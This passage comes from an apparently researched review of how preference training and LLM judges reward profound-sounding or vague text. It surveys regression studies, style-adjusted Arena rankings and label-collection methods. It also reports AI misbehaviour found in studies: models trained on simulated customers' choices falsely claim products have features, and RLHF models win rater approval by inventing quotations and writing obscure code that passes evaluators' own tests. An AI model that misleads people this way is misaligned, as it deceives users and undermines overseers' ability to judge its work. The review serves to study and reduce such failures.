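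The researchers also tested whether their findings could raise a model's win rate. They instructed four chatbots to display either the three properties that a judge preferred most or the three it preferred least. Two of the researchers then compared the chatbots' answers to 80 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's. The preferred properties raised the win rates by 0 to 3.75 percentage points, or at most three questions, while the least preferred lowered them by 2.5 to 20 points. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and the full set of 805 questions, instructions based on the properties it preferred most raised the win rates by 13 to 32 points. A property that predicts people's votes in existing data may therefore do little when a model adds it on request.

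### Finding features nobody thought of

In a regression, researchers can only find preferences for features they have listed. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used software to propose the features. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then calculated the difference between the two responses in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences to break each one into a small number of recurring patterns. A language model described each pattern in words, and a regression tested which patterns predicted raters' choices.

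Across seven datasets, a small set of these features accounted for most of what less interpretable models could predict about people's choices. Preferences differed between datasets, with Reddit users favouring jokes and informality and the raters behind two other datasets disliking them. Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that people dislike it when models admit their limits.

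The method also separates what people prefer from what a dataset can show. If the two responses in every pair are equally plain, no analysis can discover whether raters like a deep tone. So if a search of this kind doesn't find profundity, raters may be indifferent to it, or the responses may rarely have differed in it.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit by Findeis and colleagues, can test whether preference labels favour a specific trait. A language model judges which response in each pair shows more of the trait, and the software compares those judgements with the labels. Someone could run it on existing datasets within a day, using "sounds more profound" as the trait. The result would depend on whether the language model can distinguish a profound tone from real insight, so people would need to check a sample of its judgements.

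### Style-adjusted rankings in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's own researchers use a similar regression to rank models. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength and predicts votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), they added terms for style:

P(A preferred) = σ(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄)

Each d is the difference between the two responses in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The four features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. A model that wins partly by writing long, heavily formatted answers loses that advantage in the adjusted ranking.

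Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Presentation had made a real difference to the rankings, unless longer answers were also better in ways the formula left out. The researchers acknowledged that length may go together with quality.

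None of the four features measures how vague a response is or how deep it sounds. In 2025 the site's researchers also tried adjusting for emojis and for how positive or negative a response sounds. That accounts for cheerfulness, but the line about vitality and wholeness has no emoji and could pass for mildly positive. A model that won votes by sounding wise would keep most of its advantage in any of these rankings.

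### When better models also sound grander

Even a perfect measure of tone wouldn't show whether raters prefer a grand tone for its own sake, because grander responses may also be more accurate. Suppose a strong model answers 80% of questions correctly and sounds grand in 70% of its responses, while a weak model is correct 50% of the time and grand 30% of the time. For each model, grand and plain responses are equally accurate. Suppose also that raters care only about accuracy, so they choose the correct answer when only one is correct and otherwise choose at random.

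Suppose the able model wins 65% of its comparisons with the weak model. In 100 pairs, only the able model's response is grand in 49, and only the weak model's is grand in 9. The grand response wins about 32 of the 49 and 3 of the 9, or 60% of the 58 pairs. A researcher who counted these 58 pairs would report a 60% preference for grand language, although no rater had considered it.

Chatbot Arena's regression would avoid this mistake because its strength terms account for one model being better than the other. In the example, the able model wins 65% of the time whatever the tone, so the estimated effect of tone would be zero. Most of the Magpie pairs avoid it too, since the same model wrote both responses. But the same problem arises if a model writes most grandly on the questions it understands best. Its grand responses would then win more often than its plain ones because they were more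 accurate.

Adding accuracy to the regression, as Li and colleagues did with their error counts, helps only as far as the counts are right. If raters notice a mistake that the count missed, the regression may attribute their choice to another difference between the responses, such as tone. If grand responses tend to be less accurate, errors could also hide a preference for their tone, because raters who like the tone but dislike the errors might choose those responses half the time. Rewritten pairs avoid much of this problem because both versions are supposed to make the same claims.

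### What newer datasets record

Some newer datasets record more than which response a rater preferred. In HelpSteer2, people rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues later added direct preferences between responses. With both, a researcher could find the pairs in which raters preferred the response with the lower correctness rating, and check whether those responses tended to sound grander. But a halo effect could distort the correctness ratings too.

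The French government's compar:IA had collected more than 250,000 votes by early 2026, mostly on conversations in French. Its users choose their own questions, so mathematics and code make up a smaller share of them than in Skywork's data. Users can also tag a response with descriptions such as useful, complete, creative, incorrect or superficial.

The "superficial" tag is the closest thing in these datasets to a human label for vagueness. It is a poor substitute for a separate measurement, because the same person can both vote and apply the tag. Users who were charmed by a vague response won't tag it as superficial, and they may apply the tag to a response they disliked for another reason. The tags are also optional, so a missing tag doesn't mean the user found the response substantial.

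## Models compared before and after preference training

Preference datasets show which responses raters chose, but the responses rarely differ much in how profound they sound, so some researchers have studied the trained models instead. If raters reward profundity, a model trained on their choices should rate other people's profound-sounding text higher than it did before training, or write more such text itself.

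### Language models rate the psychologists' statements

In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023), Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues gave language models the psychologists' test. They used the 30 pseudo-profound statements from Pennycook and colleagues' second study, along with ten motivational quotations and ten mundane sentences. The models received the original instructions and 1-to-5 scale.

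GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, rated the pseudo-profound statements 3.70 on average, while people rated them 2.56. A 2 on the scale means "somewhat profound", so both found some depth in the statements, and GPT-4 found more. The researchers instead treated 3, the middle of the scale, as the line between profound and not profound, and concluded that the statements had fooled GPT-4 but not people.

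GPT-4's training data may have included the psychologists' paper, so the model might have recognised the statements. This probably had little effect, because the researchers found no difference in ratings between the original statements, 30 new ones from the same kinds of source, and 30 made by swapping words in the originals.

But GPT-4 also rated the mundane sentences and the motivational quotations higher than people did, and the gap didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of statement (p = 0.39). This looks more like generous scoring (a shift in response bias, in signal detection terms) than a failure to detect nonsense (a loss of sensitivity). With only ten quotations and ten mundane sentences, the test could have missed a moderate difference. If the gap really was uniform, though, it wouldn't affect which of two responses GPT-4 chose.

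The other models behaved differently. The table gives two effect sizes for each, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1. One measures the overall gap between the model's ratings and people's, and the other measures how much that gap varied between kinds of statement.

| Model | Overall gap | Variation in the gap | Ratings compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.01 | Higher for every kind |
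| Llama 2 with RLHF | 0.80 | 0.09 | Higher, especially for pseudo-profound statements |
| Llama 2 without RLHF | 0.69 | 0.13 | Higher, especially for pseudo-profound statements |
| Vicuna | 0.24 | 0.14 | Higher for pseudo-profound statements only |
| Flan-T5 | 0.00 | 0.19 | Higher for pseudo-profound statements only |
| Tk-Instruct | 0.11 | 0.16 | Lower, even for motivational quotations |

Vicuna and Flan-T5 are better examples than GPT-4 of models that rate nonsense as profound, because they overrated only the pseudo-profound statements. Both were small models even by 2023 standards.

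The researchers also tried ten versions of the instructions. One version included an example of a pseudo-profound statement and another included three, both with an explanation that the examples were not profound because the words had no meaning together. With either version, GPT-4's ratings for pseudo-profound statements fell to about the human level, while its ratings for the other two kinds didn't change significantly. GPT-4 could evidently tell the statements apart when given this help. The human participants had no such help, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 was as good as people at the original task.

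Instructions to reason first, such as "think step by step", made no significant difference. However, the researchers had the models give each rating as a single token (a word or part of a word), so the models could not write out any reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning would help.

### What changed between the two Llama models

Only the Llama 2 comparison directly concerns preference training. The version with RLHF rated every statement higher than the version without it did. Herrera-Berg and colleagues took this as a hint that RLHF makes models too credulous.

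The hint is weak because Llama 2 rated the statements much higher than people did even without RLHF. Flan-T5, which its developers trained on written tasks and not on preference labels, also overrated the pseudo-profound statements, so a model can evidently develop this bias without preference training. RLHF also didn't seem to increase Llama 2's tendency to overrate nonsense more than other statements. The gap between its ratings and people's varied slightly less across kinds of statement with RLHF (0.09) than without it (0.13), although the study tested each version against people and not against the other version. RLHF may simply have raised the model's ratings of all the statements.

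The comparison probably doesn't isolate RLHF either. Meta released Llama 2 as a base model, which only continues text, and as a chat model, which it fine-tuned on demonstrations before applying RLHF. The study doesn't name the versions it used, but if it used these two, the higher ratings could come from the demonstrations, RLHF or both. A base model may also respond to a request for a rating by simply continuing the text, so its ratings may not be comparable to a chat model's. To separate the effects of the two stages, researchers would need a third version, saved after the demonstrations and before RLHF.

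### Praise for literary nonsense

A related weakness made the news in March 2026. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to "pseudo-literary" nonsense. He started with a simple text and had the models rate increasingly far-fetched variations of it out of ten for literary quality. The simple text began "The man walked down the street. It was raining," according to The News, which carried the same AFP story.

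The models still preferred the nonsense when their reasoning features were on. Unlike GPT-4 in the single-token test, they could reason before answering, so reasoning doesn't seem to remove this preference.

Heilig asked about literary quality, not depth or accuracy. The starting text is deliberately flat, so a strange sentence can reasonably score higher. The result is clearest for variations that mean nothing, but we would need human ratings of the same texts to show that the models' taste differs from that of human readers. The tests also used finished models, so they don't show which stage of training produced the taste. The results are still a warning for developers who use such models as LLM judges.

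### An index of indifference to truth

A model that overrates profound text as a judge won't necessarily write it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied what models write. They took up Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth, and proposed a way to measure that indifference, the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

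The index compares what a model claims with what it seems to believe. Suppose a model acting as a shopping assistant describes several televisions. For each one, the researchers ask the model directly whether the television has a certain feature, and take the probability it gives to "yes" as its belief. They then check whether its reply to the customer claimed that feature. In the formula, μ₁ is the average belief for the televisions it claimed have the feature, μ₀ is the average for the others, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of televisions for which it made the claim. The result, r, is the correlation between beliefs and claims.

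Here is an invented example with four televisions, for which the model's beliefs are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Beliefs for the televisions it recommends as having the feature | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | −0.95 | 0.05 |

An honest assistant and a systematic liar (last row) both score close to 0, which fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. The formula fails in one important case, when the assistant claims that every television has the feature. There is then no second group to compare, so the correlation is undefined.

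Liang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after training them to satisfy customers. The index rose by about 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.36). When a product's description didn't mention the feature a customer wanted, Llama 3 claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When the description ruled the feature out, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to direct questions suggested that it could still identify which products had the feature, but it had become much less likely to report this information.

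The index is harder to interpret on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios that Liang and colleagues wrote for 100 kinds of AI assistant. GPT-4o scored 0.987 and GPT-4o mini 0.952, almost the maximum. The team used only scenarios in which the assistant's instructions contained an unwelcome fact, such as the high risks of an investment fund, and measured whether the assistant disclosed it. If a model believes nearly all of these facts, its beliefs vary too little to predict which ones it discloses. The index could then be high for reasons largely unrelated to indifference to the truth.

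In any case, the index can't score pseudo-profound statements, because they make no definite claim for the model to believe or doubt.

### Empty rhetoric and half-truths in a shop

The same paper counted four kinds of misleading language, and one of them, empty rhetoric, is closer to profundity. The researchers define it as fluent, superficially persuasive text that lacks substance, and connect it with the psychologists' pseudo-profound statements. The other three are weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "experts believe"), paltering (true statements that mislead by leaving something out), and confident claims without evidence. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, marked which responses contained each kind.

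All four kinds became more common after the training. The table shows the increases, apparently in percentage points, on the shopping tasks and on BullshitEval. It also shows how each kind affected buyers after the training, and how much people agreed on whether a response contained it.

| Kind of language | Increase, shopping | Increase, BullshitEval | Effect on buyers | Agreement between people (α) |
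|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Misleading half-truths | 57.8 | 7.9 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | −0.53 | 0.18 |

The effect on buyers comes from a regression. A buyer scored −1 for buying a product without the feature they needed and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price the buyer paid, so the cheapest earned a 1. With the other three kinds of language held constant, misleading half-truths lowered the score by 0.89, almost half the scale. The regression showed no sign that empty rhetoric harmed buyers.

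That is partly because the buyer in the shop task needs only one fact, whether the product has a certain feature, and a flowery sentence beside that fact does little damage. But someone who asks how to manage an illness and receives only flowery sentences gets no answer. The regression could also understate the harm if flowery language distracts buyers from a half-truth in the same response, because it would attribute the bad purchase to the half-truth.

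The examples sound more like advertising than wisdom. In one, a customer wants a television with an OLED screen, but the assistant's information doesn't give the screen type for two of the three models. Before the training, the assistant says so and offers to look at other options. Afterwards, it tells the customer that those two televisions could deliver "superior picture quality with deeper blacks". This claim is vague and persuasive but not profound, so the 39.8-point rise is evidence about sales talk, and only indirectly about profundity.

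Human judgements of the categories are also uncertain. The α in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between raters and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values are very low. They come from 1,200 people, ten for each combination of 30 scenarios and four categories. The majority judgement of ten people is more reliable than one person's judgement. By the standard formula for pooling raters, its reliability would be roughly 0.7 for empty rhetoric but only about 0.2 for weasel words. The LLM judge agreed with the majority about empty rhetoric in 70% of scenarios.

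In a second study, the team showed 300 people the judge's verdicts and reasoning and asked whether they agreed. For empty rhetoric, they agreed 96% of the time. But the team acknowledges that seeing the judge's reasoning probably influenced their answers, so the much lower figure from the independent study is a better guide to how often people agree with the judge.

### The raters were language models

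The trained models came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The feedback used to train them came from another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, although the name RLHF implies that it came from people. *RLHS* had Llama play a customer who talked to two versions of the assistant, decided what to buy, and then chose the conversation it preferred, without knowing whether the product was suitable. The team collected 10,000 of these simulated choices for training on each kind of task.

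*Machine Bullshit* scored buyers' decisions and describes those buyers as human, but the only studies with people it reports are the two on labelling the categories, so the buyers were probably simulated too. If so, the increase in empty rhetoric shows how one language model's preferences affected another model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges can respond to vague language very differently from people, so we can't assume that human raters would have rewarded the same style.

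The earlier paper also tested 200 real people, who shopped with one of two assistants. One had learned from the simulated customers' immediate choices, and the other from choices they made after learning how the purchase had turned out. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the two about equally, giving the first an average of 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69. They didn't notice that the first assistant was misleading them.

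The simulated customers seem to have been easier to impress. In *Machine Bullshit*, more than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top rating of 5, so the average would be above 4.2 even if all the others received a 1. The two figures may come from different versions of the trained models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In the published examples, the "before" model already greets customers politely and offers help like a finished chatbot, so it may be one of Meta's chat models, which had been through RLHF with human labels. If so, the comparison shows the effect of extra training on simulated feedback, not of preference training as a whole.

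### Arguments that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's work before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions had already been trained on demonstrations, so the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than the Llama 2 study does.

For the reading task, a small Llama 2 model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The team trained the model with two different reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For a programming task, the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

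The team then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience to judge whether the outputs were correct. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output.

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
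|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in share approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Incorrect outputs approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after the training, but people approved of them more often. To measure how convincing the mistakes were, the team looked only at questions that both versions got wrong. In all three settings, people accepted many more of the incorrect outputs produced after training.

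The readers had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words. Even before the training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The result therefore applies best to raters who can't check much of what they read.

The trained model won approval by arguing more consistently for wrong answers and making up better evidence, not by sounding profound. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In one case, the trained model invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the reader wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. These details weren't vague, since anyone with enough time could have checked them against the passage.

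The programming results more closely resemble the effects of obscure writing. After training, the model's incorrect programs were more complicated in structure and harder to read. Evaluators couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but it passed all the tests the evaluator wrote. The obscurity helped by hiding mistakes, whether or not evaluators admired it.

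### The missing passages

Other researchers later examined the code and found that, in the reading task, both reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the passage, they couldn't determine which answer was right and could only reward arguments that sounded good. The model in training was given only the first 482 tokens of each passage, while the full passages averaged about 5,000. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it classified between 86% and 89% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, the model could learn to argue more persuasively but not to answer correctly.

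They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to 72%, and the reward also rose. In the original experiment, the reward rose but accuracy stayed near 50%.

The missing text may not fully explain why reward rose while accuracy fell. When the researchers shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and the new instructions, the model learned little, but this pattern didn't return, so the choice of model or instructions must have mattered too. The researchers also tested only one of the three settings and didn't ask people to judge the new outputs, so we don't know how convincing the newer model's remaining mistakes would have been.

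The original team replied that they had designed the supervision to be flawed, because busy human raters can't check long documents either. They stood by their claim that the model had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it to.

The criticism greatly weakens the study as evidence about well-run training. Developers would normally give both models the material they need, and in the corrected experiment it was easier to earn reward by being truthful than by being persuasive. But the reply has some force for questions that raters can't check. A rater who knows nothing about a disease, much like a reward model without the passage, has little but the quality of the writing to go on. Neither version of the experiment measures how many preference labels come from such raters.

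### How a tone can spread when nobody rewards it

Even a comparison with human labels and full information wouldn't prove that raters wanted the changes it found. Training on preference labels rewards whole responses, so a feature can become more common just because it often occurs alongside one that raters preferred.

Suppose raters reward warmth but not depth. A warm response scores 0.32 points more than a cool one, which corresponds to a 58% preference for the warm response. In the starting model, 20% of responses are warm. Half of the warm responses and 5% of the cool ones sound profound, so 14% of all responses do. With β at 0.1, the idealised training formula multiplies the odds of a warm response by about 25, which raises the share of warm responses from 20% to 86%. If the same fractions of warm and cool responses still sound profound after training, the overall share that sound profound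 rises from 14% to 44%, even though raters had no preference for a profound tone.

A before-and-after comparison can also miss a preference. If raters liked a profound tone but disliked the long answers that usually came with it, the two preferences could offset each other, and training could leave the tone no more common than before.

Changes can also come from a reward model that fits the labels poorly, or from the prompt. In Liang and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-4o mini to reason before it replied increased its empty rhetoric on BullshitEval by 20.9 points, and telling it to serve a company's interests as well as the user's increased it by 16.0, both without any new training. A developer who changed the prompt while comparing an older model with a newer one could easily blame the raters for a difference the prompt caused.

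To test whether raters' taste caused a change in tone, researchers could save the model immediately before and after reinforcement learning, count the profound-sounding responses from each version, and check whether the preference labels and the reward model favour that tone in matched pairs. They could also train a second model on the same prompts, using only pairs of responses that sound equally profound. If profound-sounding responses became just as common in that model, raters' liking for the tone wouldn't be the cause.

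## Trials of ways to collect labels

Developers can try to keep profundity bias out of preference labels by changing the questions raters answer, the raters themselves, the help they get, or when they give a verdict. Researchers have tested changes of each kind, but they measured accuracy, agreement between raters, or the quality of people's purchases, not whether raters became less drawn to profound-sounding text. We can therefore only infer from these results how the changes would affect profundity bias.

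Raters who mistake a profound tone for accuracy should choose differently when they have help checking claims. Raters who simply like the tone can check every claim and still choose the same response, so the developer has to ask them a narrower question or record their judgments of taste and accuracy separately.

### Separate scores for correctness and helpfulness

A rater who gives a single verdict has to combine her enjoyment of the prose with her opinion of the facts. If she scores them separately, she can reward a response she enjoyed and still mark it as wrong or incomplete.

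In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 American raters score responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then trained a reward model to predict all five scores. They argue that predicting verbosity separately helps the model distinguish a long response from a good one. For the same reason, a developer could add a score for how profound a response sounds.

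The scores for correctness and helpfulness were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.943. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy had become the main difference between responses, because almost all of them were coherent. The definitions also overlap, since a response had to be complete as well as accurate to get full marks for correctness. But the same people gave both scores, so a halo effect could have raised or lowered the two together.

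A rough test based on agreement between raters gives reason to doubt that one person's scores for correctness and helpfulness are separate measurements. For both scores, agreement was about 0.79, where 1 is perfect. By the standard formula for pooling raters, the average of three such scores has a reliability of about 0.92. If raters' mistakes about correctness were unrelated to their mistakes about helpfulness, the two averages should correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if the qualities were identical. The actual correlation was slightly higher, so mistakes about one score probably carried over to the other, though this doesn't show that tone caused them.

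Good agreement was also hard to reach. At first, raters' agreement on helpfulness was only 0.465. It rose after the team clarified the instructions, dropped unreliable raters and kept the three closest scores out of as many as five. The team and its contractor threw out about half of the annotations. Agreement on coherence, the rating that should catch sentences nobody can interpret, reached only 0.43, perhaps partly because most responses scored near the top.

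*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the next dataset, whose guidelines list correctness first and overall helpfulness last. Raters then compare the two responses and justify their choice in 10 to 50 words. This order should make raters look for errors before they reach an overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had looked for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely. The new dataset also differs from HelpSteer2 in its prompts, models and raters, so comparing the two couldn't isolate the effect of the order.

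Raters for HelpSteer3 skipped any request for medical, legal or financial advice, and one example in the guidelines is a question about what to do when feeling depressed. The dataset therefore leaves out many of the questions where a beautifully written response with no real answer could do the most harm. The team also removed pairs on which raters disagreed strongly, partly because it considered such tasks too subjective. This filter would remove pairs on which raters split because some love a deep tone and others can't stand it.

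### Marking faults one sentence at a time

Even a separate score for correctness covers the whole response, so one impressive sentence can raise a rater's opinion of the rest. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, instead asked raters to mark the faults in each answer. The raters had passages with the information needed to answer each question. They highlighted any text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any statement that was incorrect or that they couldn't verify from the passages. They also noted missing information and rewrote the answer to fix every fault.

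This method suits profundity bias because raters can fault a statement that isn't false. A rater who can't find the body's "forgotten wholeness" in a passage about exercise would mark the phrase as unverifiable or irrelevant, even if she likes it. The method could therefore limit the effect of taste as well as misjudgement, though the study didn't include sentences of this kind.

Wu and colleagues also collected ordinary preferences from the same raters. The raters agreed more about faults than about preferences, although they often disagreed about exactly where a fault began and ended. Each task took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. In that time, a rater marked the faults in one answer or compared four answers, which gives six pairs, so marking faults cost about four times as much per answer.

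The team trained one reward model for each kind of fault, and another on raters' overall preferences. The model for missing information correctly predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time, while the preference model predicted their choices only 57.2% of the time. People apparently agree more, and models learn more easily, when the question is specific.

The researchers then trained a small language model on each set of rewards. On 200 test questions, raters found fewer factual errors in the answers of the model trained on fault labels than in those of the model trained on preferences. They rated its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, a difference of 12 questions that could easily be chance.

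Fault marking can fail if the penalties are out of balance. When the team removed the reward for relevance, answers became about 76% longer because the model copied text from the passages. Answers became short and left out relevant information when the team removed the reward for completeness. A project that penalised only empty sentences might teach a model to say very little.

Raters also need a reference to check answers against. No set of passages covers a question like how to live after a divorce, so raters have to decide for themselves what counts as empty. A project could ask them to apply the definition of empty rhetoric from Liang and colleagues, but people who applied it agreed so little that the project would need many raters per response or a more concrete question.

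### A checklist for each question

A rubric is a list of criteria that raters use to score a response. For the exercise question, a rubric might give one point for naming a specific effect on the body and another for saying how much exercise it takes to produce that effect. A line about vitality and wholeness would earn neither point, even if the rater liked it.

The most direct test, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave 51 practising lawyers responses to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as summarising a court order or revising a contract clause. One language model wrote the responses at three levels of quality, following instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate on analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored one response at each level with an expert-written rubric or compared the three in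 pairs. The researchers checked how often each method put the responses in the intended order.

| | Expert rubrics | Choices between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality response scored higher or chosen | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rubrics did poorly mainly because they rarely distinguished between the responses. On individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons between responses at different levels were ties. A rubric can only reward strengths its author thought of, and the lawyers may have noticed others.

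But the better responses were usually longer, and the lawyers may have been choosing responses for their length. To test this, the researchers regenerated the weaker response in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, then had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. The lawyers had originally chosen the better response 66.9% of the time, 16.9 points above chance, and the researchers estimate that about 66% of that advantage was associated with length. Without those roughly 11 points, the lawyers would have chosen the better response about 56% of the time, only slightly more often than the rubrics scored it higher. This may underestimate the lawyers, because a thorough legal memo often has to be long.

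We can't tell from the experiment whether rubrics reduce profundity bias, because its definition of quality included analytical depth and nuance. A lawyer who chose a response because it seemed deep would have counted as correct, whether or not the analysis was sound. Yang and colleagues also point out that rubrics are open to halo effects, since a rater's overall impression can influence her scores on each criterion. This would affect a criterion such as "shows insight" more than one such as "gives a dose".

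Comparing items in pairs also avoids differences in how raters use a scoring scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, raters' average scores for single items ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Raters agreed more closely when they compared pairs. However, agreement about aesthetics means shared taste, and raters who all like a deep tone will also agree.

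Writing a rubric for every question takes expert time, so some researchers train a model to write them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learned to write rubrics from experts' choices between research reports. On new pairs of reports, its rubrics predicted the experts' choices 65.7% of the time. If the experts preferred reports that sounded profound, the model could learn to write criteria that reward sounding profound, and a developer might then mistake the experts' shared taste for an objective standard.

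### Restating the claim before choosing

Developers could ask raters to write down the main claim of each response in plain words before they choose the one they prefer. A rater who finds nothing to write has direct evidence that the response is empty. This step should help raters who mistake a deep tone for substance, but it may do little for raters who know that a response is empty and like it anyway.

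Some existing projects have had raters write as well as choose. Wu and colleagues had raters rewrite each answer to correct its faults, which is hard to do for a sentence without a clear meaning. HelpSteer3's raters justified their choices, but they could write "more insightful" without saying what the insight was. Neither project compared these raters with raters who only chose, so they don't show whether the writing changes choices.

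The method would add time to every comparison. It could also backfire if a rater does what Dalton did with a random sentence, and credits a vague response with a meaning she supplied herself. Comparing several raters' restatements would help expose this.

### Specialists and crowdworkers

The experiments with equations and neuroscience suggested that people who know a subject are harder to impress with irrelevant detail. Raters also differ in how many errors they catch. Hosking and colleagues found far more factual errors than their crowdworkers did.

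Wang, Zeng and colleagues recruited raters with relevant degrees for scientific questions and with software engineering experience for code. Specialists should be less likely to mistake a profound tone for accuracy in their own field, but there is less reason to expect their taste in prose to differ from other people's.

Experts also disagree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, three experts judged each pair of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. After allowing for chance, agreement was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and lowest for the arts (0.35) and daily life (0.37). Profundity bias is probably hardest to control in subjects like the arts and daily life, where experts can settle fewer questions.

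Hiring specialists is expensive. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125. The whole project cost about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement. The lawyers' choices were still closely tied to the length of the responses, so expertise doesn't guarantee that raters will look past surface features.

### Screening raters with nonsense

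A cheaper option is to test raters before hiring them. A project could ask applicants to rate the psychologists' random sentences and turn away people who rate "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" as very profound. The test takes only a few minutes, but the psychologists didn't study whether people who rate nonsense as less profound also produce better preference labels.

The test should include meaningful sentences too, so that it doesn't reject people just for rating everything generously. Pairs of chatbot responses would also be better than single sentences, since raters will judge such pairs in the job. Candidates can easily look up published items, so a project would need to write new ones and replace them regularly.

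A more serious objection is that screening could remove people with legitimate tastes. Dalton knew that a computer had written his sentence and valued it anyway. Since believers in the paranormal tend to rate random sentences higher, a screen based on those ratings could exclude people partly for their beliefs. A chatbot trained on the remaining ratings might suit sceptics but sound cold to everyone else, including people who come to it for comfort.

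The objection is right about screens that test what people like, but it is much weaker against a screen that tests whether they can tell a useful answer from an empty one. A project could show candidates one answer of each kind to a practical question and ask which would let someone solve the problem. Someone who loves mystical poetry can pass that test. The project could then use the screen only to choose raters for factual questions, and let raters follow their own taste on requests for poems or consolation.

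Many projects also drop raters who often disagree with the others, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2. This is risky when most raters share a bias. If seven raters in ten reward a deep tone, the other three will look unreliable, and removing them strengthens the bias in the labels.

### Sources, critiques and debates

Developers can also give raters something to check responses against. HelpSteer3's guidelines encourage raters to search the web but forbid AI tools. Permission to search isn't enough on its own, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were told to look facts up and still missed most of the errors. Wu and colleagues gave raters the relevant passages and required them to mark each fault, which makes it harder to skip the checking.

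A language model can also help raters by writing critiques. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, and the critiques also helped them find flaws that others had planted to mislead them. A model could also point out that a paragraph makes no checkable claim, but the experiment covered only errors and omissions in summaries.

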